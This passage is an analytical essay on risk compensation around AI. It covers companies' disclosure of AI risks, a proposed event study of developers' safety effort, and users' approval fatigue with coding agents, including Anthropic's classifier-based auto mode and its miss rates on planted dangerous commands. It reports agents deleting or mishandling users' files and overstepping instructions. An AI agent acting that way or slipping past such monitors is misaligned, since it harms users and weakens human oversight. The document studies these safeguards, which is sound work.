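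In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

Acknowledgement is a weak measure of effort, because a company can work on a risk without mentioning it or mention it without doing anything. The survey also covers only early 2026 and leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly traded. Repeating it every year could show whether companies acknowledge fewer risks in quiet periods.

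Compulsory reporting would produce better data, but could also change the behaviour it measures. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. These companies then cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. If a law required AI developers to publish their safety spending, some might raise it for appearances.

### An event study of AI developers

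An event study measures how behaviour changes around dated events, as the coal mining study did with disasters. For AI, researchers would need monthly records from as many developers as possible. These should cover safety staff, computing power used for safety, hours of testing before each release, and how widely the developer released each model. Developers could give this information in confidence to a regulator or auditor.

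The mining study would be a good template, but it did not measure how much the mines' perceived risk or expected losses rose after a nearby disaster. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the elasticity of safety effort with respect to perceived risk. An AI study would have to ask developers for their risk estimates before and after each important test, incident or new safeguard.

One possible model, which adapts the mining study's method, is

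ln E(i,t) = a(i) + m(t) + Σ b(k)·S(i,t−k) + controls + error.

E(i,t) is developer i's safety effort in month t, a(i) is that developer's usual level, and m(t) captures changes common to all developers that month. S is the change in log perceived risk caused by unexpected news, and k is the number of months since the news arrived. The controls are rivals' releases, new laws and press coverage. The coefficient b(k) is the elasticity after k months. If b(k) shrinks in the months after bad news while the developer's risk estimate stays high, caution has faded without a good reason.

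In an invented example, a new safeguard lowers a developer's estimate of the yearly risk from 10% to 5%. Over the next six months, its safety computing falls from 100 units to 80, while that of similar developers without a new safeguard grows from 100 to 110. Its effort falls by 27% relative to theirs, which gives an elasticity of about 0.46. A researcher who ignored the other developers would get 0.32.

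To separate perceived risk from other explanations, the study would need events that affect one without the others:

| Explanation | When effort should change | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | When the developer learns of a test result or incident | Private findings, before anyone outside knows |
| Publicity | When the public finds out | The same incident before and after disclosure |
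| Competition | When a rival releases or delays a model | Similar incidents with and without a rival close behind |
| Law | When lawmakers announce a rule or it takes effect | Developers that the rule covers and those it does not |

The gap between discovery and disclosure is especially useful for separating the effects of perceived risk and publicity. OpenAI learned of some serious incidents months before it made them public. If its effort rose on discovery, publicity itself cannot have been the cause, though expected publicity may have been. If effort rose only on disclosure, a change in perceived risk is an unlikely cause. Viral warnings from former employees that contain no new evidence allow a test of whether publicity alone raises effort.

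The effect of law is harder to isolate because the same rules cover most leading developers at the same time. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices match requirements in California and the European Union. If every large developer adjusted at once, the change would appear in the study as part of the common monthly trend.

Widely known incidents create a similar problem. A mining disaster drew attention mainly in its own region, so distant mines could serve as a comparison group. The whole AI industry knew about the Hugging Face breach, and a rival may have learned nearly as much from it as OpenAI did. The study would then measure only how much more OpenAI responded than its rivals did. Researchers could check whether developers with similar models or testing systems reacted more than others, much as Gowrisankaran and colleagues checked whether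 nearby mines did.

Low safety effort can also cause incidents, just as risky sex spread HIV in the places Oster studied. If a developer cut testing in March and had an accident in May, its effort might have recovered in June even without the accident. The researchers should check whether effort was already changing before each event. They could also study events that depend partly on luck, such as a flaw that one company's monitor happened to catch before another's.

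The few cases above cannot be used to estimate an elasticity, because they give no numbers for perceived risk before and after, and hardly any for effort. They are also a biased sample, since companies usually want people to know when they pause training but have no reason to announce that they shortened their tests after a quiet year.

Even with perfect figures, one case would not be enough to estimate the elasticity precisely. Suppose that a developer's safety effort typically drifts by about 25% relative to its peers' over six months for unrelated reasons. One event that halves perceived risk would then give an elasticity with a margin of error of about 0.7 either way. An estimate of 0.5 would be consistent both with no response and with effort falling more than proportionally to risk. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 would require about 13 independent events of that size.

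## How users' caution changes as AI tools seem safer

Users of AI tools resemble the person in the disease model more than developers do, because users often suffer from their own carelessness. Someone who lets an AI agent tidy a folder unsupervised may lose the folder, though at work part of the loss may fall on an employer or its customers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the users had let the agent act without asking for approval. These figures don't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with it went well.

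Users might check a tool less because errors have become too rare to justify the effort, because constant requests for approval have worn them out, or because people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Only the first is the deliberate choice in Philipson's model, and researchers can rarely tell from usage data which cause is responsible.

### When checking is no longer worth the effort

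Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking an answer takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that an uncaught error wastes four hours of the user's time. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 2.6% of answers contain an error. This threshold is the counterpart of the reservation prevalence.

| Answers with an error | Does the user check? | Answers with an uncaught error | Average cost per answer |
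|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 1% | 7.4 minutes |
| 2% | No | 2% | 4.8 minutes |
| 1% | No | 1% | 2.4 minutes |

When the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, twice as many errors get through. At 1%, the user is exactly as exposed to errors as at 5%, so the only benefit of the improvement is saved time.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, models a worker who can submit an AI's output without checking it. If the employer bases pay only on whether the final result is correct, the cost of keeping the worker attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. For example, if checking takes effort the worker values at $1 and catches 80% of errors, the bonus for a correct result must be at least $12.50 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and at least $1,250 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

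Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters before AI chatbots were common. Each judged 44 job applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some had help from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, others from one that was right about 85%, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice more often and made less accurate decisions. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

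In Dell'Acqua's model, the combined accuracy of the person and the AI falls and then rises as the AI improves. People do all the work themselves if the AI is useless, and a perfect AI needs no help, so mistakes happen between these extremes. People who underrate the AI make better decisions because they keep checking its work, but this result depends on the model's assumption that a person who makes an effort is always right.

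Checking less is not always a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as relying on a system beyond its capabilities, which they say is usually unintentional, whereas the user in the example above knows the error rate and accepts it. But they also warn that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the skill to do it themselves. Someone who gave up condoms can start using them again when prevalence rises, but a programmer who hasn't read code closely for two years may find it harder to go back to checking.

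### Fatigue from repeated approvals

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before each action. Approval fatigue occurs when people stop reading these prompts because they have answered so many. This fatigue depends on the number of prompts, so it can occur even if the agent has become more dangerous.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not by itself show inattention, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval is more informative. They seem to pay more attention when judging a whole approach, though they may reject a plan because they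 dislike it rather than because it is unsafe.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user approved a command without being able to tell what it would do to their files. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips these prompts.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants examined an agent's actions depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that stopped asking about actions a user had often approved might be relying on approvals the user gave only out of fatigue.

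In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who knew of none.

That is the opposite of a prevalence response, but it could have the same explanation as the link between risky sex and HIV in Oster's raw data. Developers who give agents a lot of freedom may experience or hear about more incidents. The survey cannot show whether individual developers become more careful after learning of an incident. Its participants also came from social media, referrals and a paid research platform, so they may not be typical.

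### Missing what rarely appears

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport security staff and drivers, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

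The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some of these misses come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people who rarely see a target answer too quickly, but catch many of their mistakes if they can correct their last response. An undo button might therefore help a user who has just approved something dangerous, if the action is reversible.

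In Wolfe's experiment, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they missed fewer in total. In 1,000 displays, they would miss about 35 of 500 targets at the higher prevalence and 3 of 10 at the lower, a fall of 91%. If they had stayed equally alert, misses would have fallen by 98%. Misses would have fallen even if people had missed all 10 targets at the lower prevalence.

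The more errors a user already misses, the less damage a loss of attention can do. Giving up checking can let through at most five times as many errors if the user was missing 20% of them, but only about 16% more if the user was missing 86%.

| Why people check less | What causes it | What should restore checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | Errors become rarer or cheaper | News of errors, or higher stakes |
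| Approval fatigue | Many prompts, whatever the danger | Fewer prompts, or a break |
| Rarity | Few real dangers among many checks | More frequent targets, or time to correct hasty answers |

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's instruction and the point where Claude stops), compared with 5% for new users.

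Users may have relaxed because little had gone wrong (disinhibition), or learned which tasks they could safely leave to Claude (skill). Anthropic prefers a third explanation, that users change how they supervise. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions counts against simple disinhibition, since people who no longer cared would presumably interrupt less. But many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

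The figures are also averages over all users, so they don't show that the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions were automatic and had no interruptions, while the rest had them in 15% of turns. If all sessions were the same length, the average would still be 9%, even though nobody would be correcting Claude in the automatic sessions.

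Part of the increase in automatic approval may come from the product's design. When Anthropic did the study, every new user started with manual approval, so anyone who preferred automatic approval had to switch to it later. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Users may also intervene less because a tool needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

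Watching an agent and stepping in when it goes wrong works well if the user can undo its mistakes, but stepping in may come too late to save a deleted database. In a separate sample from other companies' software built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. A user who reviewed each of those before it ran and only watched the rest would lose little protection. The study does not show whether experienced users make that distinction. Another useful test would be whether automatic approval becomes less common after a widely reported accident, as disinhibition would predict.

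### A planted dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so the user no longer has to approve each action.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to compare the automated check with human review. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

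Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the command went through. The disease model predicts that such people will take few precautions, and developers protecting their own work might take more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

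The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but testers may also have learned from the harmless prompts that dangerous ones were rare. By the rule of three, 50 harmless prompts in a row suggest that at most about 6% are dangerous, so a tester might have decided that reading them was a waste of time. The rarity effect also predicts a decline. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a 50th prompt, so part of the fall could reflect who was left rather than a change in behaviour. An experiment that separately varied breaks, stakes and the number of dangerous prompts could distinguish these explanations.

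Human review would have added very little to the automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If human and automated failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder than average for people to catch as well.

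### Safer checks and longer unsupervised work

By the testers' results, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands get past a human reviewer and 11 get past the automated check. The number of dangerous commands would have to rise almost eightfold to cancel the gain. How much an individual user gains depends on how that person supervised the agent before:

| Earlier supervision | Dangerous commands let through, per 100 | Let through by the automated check | Rise in dangerous commands that cancels the gain |
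|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 11 | 9.1 times |
| Same as the average tester | 86 | 11 | 7.8 times |
| A careful reviewer who catches 90% (invented) | 10 | 11 | No gain to cancel |

People who carefully review every action could be less safe after switching to the check, even if they give the agent no extra work. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and called the switch "arguably a regression" for these users. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

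Anthropic promotes auto mode as a more practical way to leave Claude running unsupervised for hours, and one customer uses it for research agents that work overnight. Suppose a user who supervised an agent for one hour a day now leaves it running for eight, and dangerous commands are equally common in each hour. The chance of harm per hour falls by 87%, but the user faces slightly more danger per day than before. The agent also does eight times as much work, so the user may consider the extra risk worthwhile.

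The average change is probably much smaller. Among teams and businesses that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more proposed code changes. If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, the number getting through would still fall by 84%. But the number of code changes is a weak guide to exposure, because developers could hand over riskier tasks without submitting more code. Each failure could also do more harm if nobody notices it until morning. If each missed command did three times as much damage, a 2.6-fold rise in dangerous commands would cancel the gain.

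The benefit appears smaller in real sessions than with the planted commands. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover whole sessions, so they partly reflect how people used each mode. But people chose their own mode, and the figures leave out unflagged sessions. If auto mode led to more or longer sessions, total harm could fall by less than the percentages suggest.

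Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to attacks.

An automated check could also make human review more effective. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured for an earlier version. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see far fewer prompts, and about 18% of them would be for dangerous actions. This should reduce fatigue and the rarity effect, but the person would never see the dangerous actions that the check let through.

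Users say they would delegate more if safeguards were better. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. This would be a deployment response by users, though the survey cannot show how much more they would actually delegate.

### Warnings that also reassure

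A safeguard that only warns people can reduce their caution too. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (*Safety Nudges*, 2026) tested a browser tool that marks chatbot answers for problems such as overconfidence or possibly invented facts. The tool recorded its warnings without showing them to the 45 participants in the first week, then displayed them in the second.

Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

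In the second week, participants also reported less of all five checking habits, such as checking cited sources and comparing chatbots. Only the fall in seeking other viewpoints was significant, from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. Some described the tool as a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Two to three weeks later, when asked about using chatbots without the tool, 26 said they now verified answers more than before the study and two said they did so less.

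This pattern is consistent with risk compensation, in which people check less while the tool is monitoring and more once it is gone. But the study had no comparison group, and the two surveys asked about different periods, so people may have used chatbots for different things in the second week. The later answers are also self-reported.

Trusting unflagged answers is risky because the tool makes mistakes. In a test on 100 conversations, its verdict on whether there was a problem matched the researchers' judgement 75% of the time. In a hypothetical example, a user catches half of all errors alone, and a tool flags 70% of all errors. If the user now checks only flagged answers and catches every error in them, the share caught rises to 70%. It would reach 85% if the user also kept checking unflagged answers as carefully as before. For someone who used to catch 80% alone, checking only flagged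 answers would lower the share to 70%.

### Experiments on perceived safety

No experiment seems to have varied what people believe about an AI tool's safety and then measured how much risk they take with it. Dell'Acqua's study comes closest, but it varied the AI's accuracy and measured people's effort. The experiments that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares gave people cues about AI errors, such as warnings or descriptions of where a system tends to fail. They measured scepticism, verification and reliance, but not whether people gave the AI riskier work.

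*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* includes a test with roughly the right design, but its subjects are language models. Each model reads about a risky choice and gives the probability that it would go ahead. In one version, a new rule has made the choice safer, and the difference between the answers with and without the rule measures risk compensation.

Researchers could adapt this for people who use coding agents. These users meet Hedlund's four conditions for compensation, since they know about the safeguard, feel its effect, save time by delegating more and can often choose what to delegate. Participants would all use the same agent in a simulated workplace, but the strength of the automated check would vary between them, and each would know how strong theirs was. They would need to lose part of their pay if the agent caused damage, so that they had the stake Anthropic's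 testers lacked. The researchers would record which tasks people handed over, how long they left the agent alone and how often they looked at its work. If a better check missed half as many dangerous actions but led people to expose themselves to more than twice as many, more dangerous actions would get through.
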